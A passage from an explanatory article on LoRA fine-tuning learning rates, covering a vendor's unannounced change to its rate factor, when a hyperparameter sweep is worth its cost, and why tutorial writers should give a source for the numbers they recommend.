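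By July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* put the LoRA learning rate at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate, a factor the company describes as accurate across model sizes. New readers can use this factor without knowing about the old one. For a developer switching a 70-billion-weight model to LoRA from full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the correction lowers the LoRA rate from 0.00128 to 0.0001.

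The new version doesn't mention the old factors, so earlier readers get no notice of the change. The function that used to return 32 or 128 now returns 10, so an unedited script that calls it can train at a very different rate after an update. A dated note of the change would have warned the function's users.

### How much checking is reasonable

One reason to check a number is that checking is cheap. A $56 sweep can find a difference like the three points that Lee and colleagues' Gemma model lost at 0.0002, and a bad setting can cause a much larger loss. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 09* advises, "Rather than guessing, run a sweep," and includes a tool that automates the search.

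The company's own results also provide the best argument against running a sweep. If a tested formula comes within 0.5% of the lowest loss, a sweep can gain very little, and the developer might do better to spend the day improving the data. Baseten's finding that using a single learning rate raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats also supports this. A small team also has a dozen other borrowed settings and can't sweep them all.

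Each argument holds for some numbers. Someone who has a Llama or Qwen model and a formula that its makers tested on those families can reasonably use it without testing it further. Someone with another kind of model and a learning rate from an unsourced tutorial knows much less. Three runs, at that rate, a third of it and three times it, would show whether it is badly wrong. The full 15 runs make sense when many people will use the model, when the team will retrain it every month on new data, or when a mistake could make it unsafe.

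The first step in every check is to read the source. Finding the condition about larger models in *QLoRA*, or the missing settings in *DeepSeekMath*, takes a few minutes and no compute. Language models can now do much of this reading, if the developer asks for the exact passage and looks it up in the source.

### What tutorials and videos have to show

Tutorials and videos have no known equivalent of the conference checklist, and writers and presenters decide for themselves what to show. YouTube's 2024 rule on AI content requires creators to label realistic footage that they have altered or generated, but it exempts the use of AI to write a script and doesn't require a source for numbers.

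Some guides offer a general assurance instead of a source for each number. Unsloth describes its guide to LoRA settings as drawing on "hundreds of research papers and experiments" and recommends its own defaults. The description may well be true, but a reader who wants to check one number needs to know which paper or experiment supports it.

It is reasonable to ask hobbyists to give a source for the numbers in their tutorials, but not to ask every one of them to run a sweep first, which would mostly reduce the number of tutorials. Beside a learning rate of 0.0002, a writer could add a comment such as "LLaMA 7B and 13B, rank 64, alpha 16, batch 16; 0.0001 for larger models; from the QLoRA paper's appendix", and a presenter could put the same line in the video's description. A writer who tried the number and found that it worked could put "worked once on my data, not compared with other values".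 That is just as short, and readers would know how much testing is left to do.
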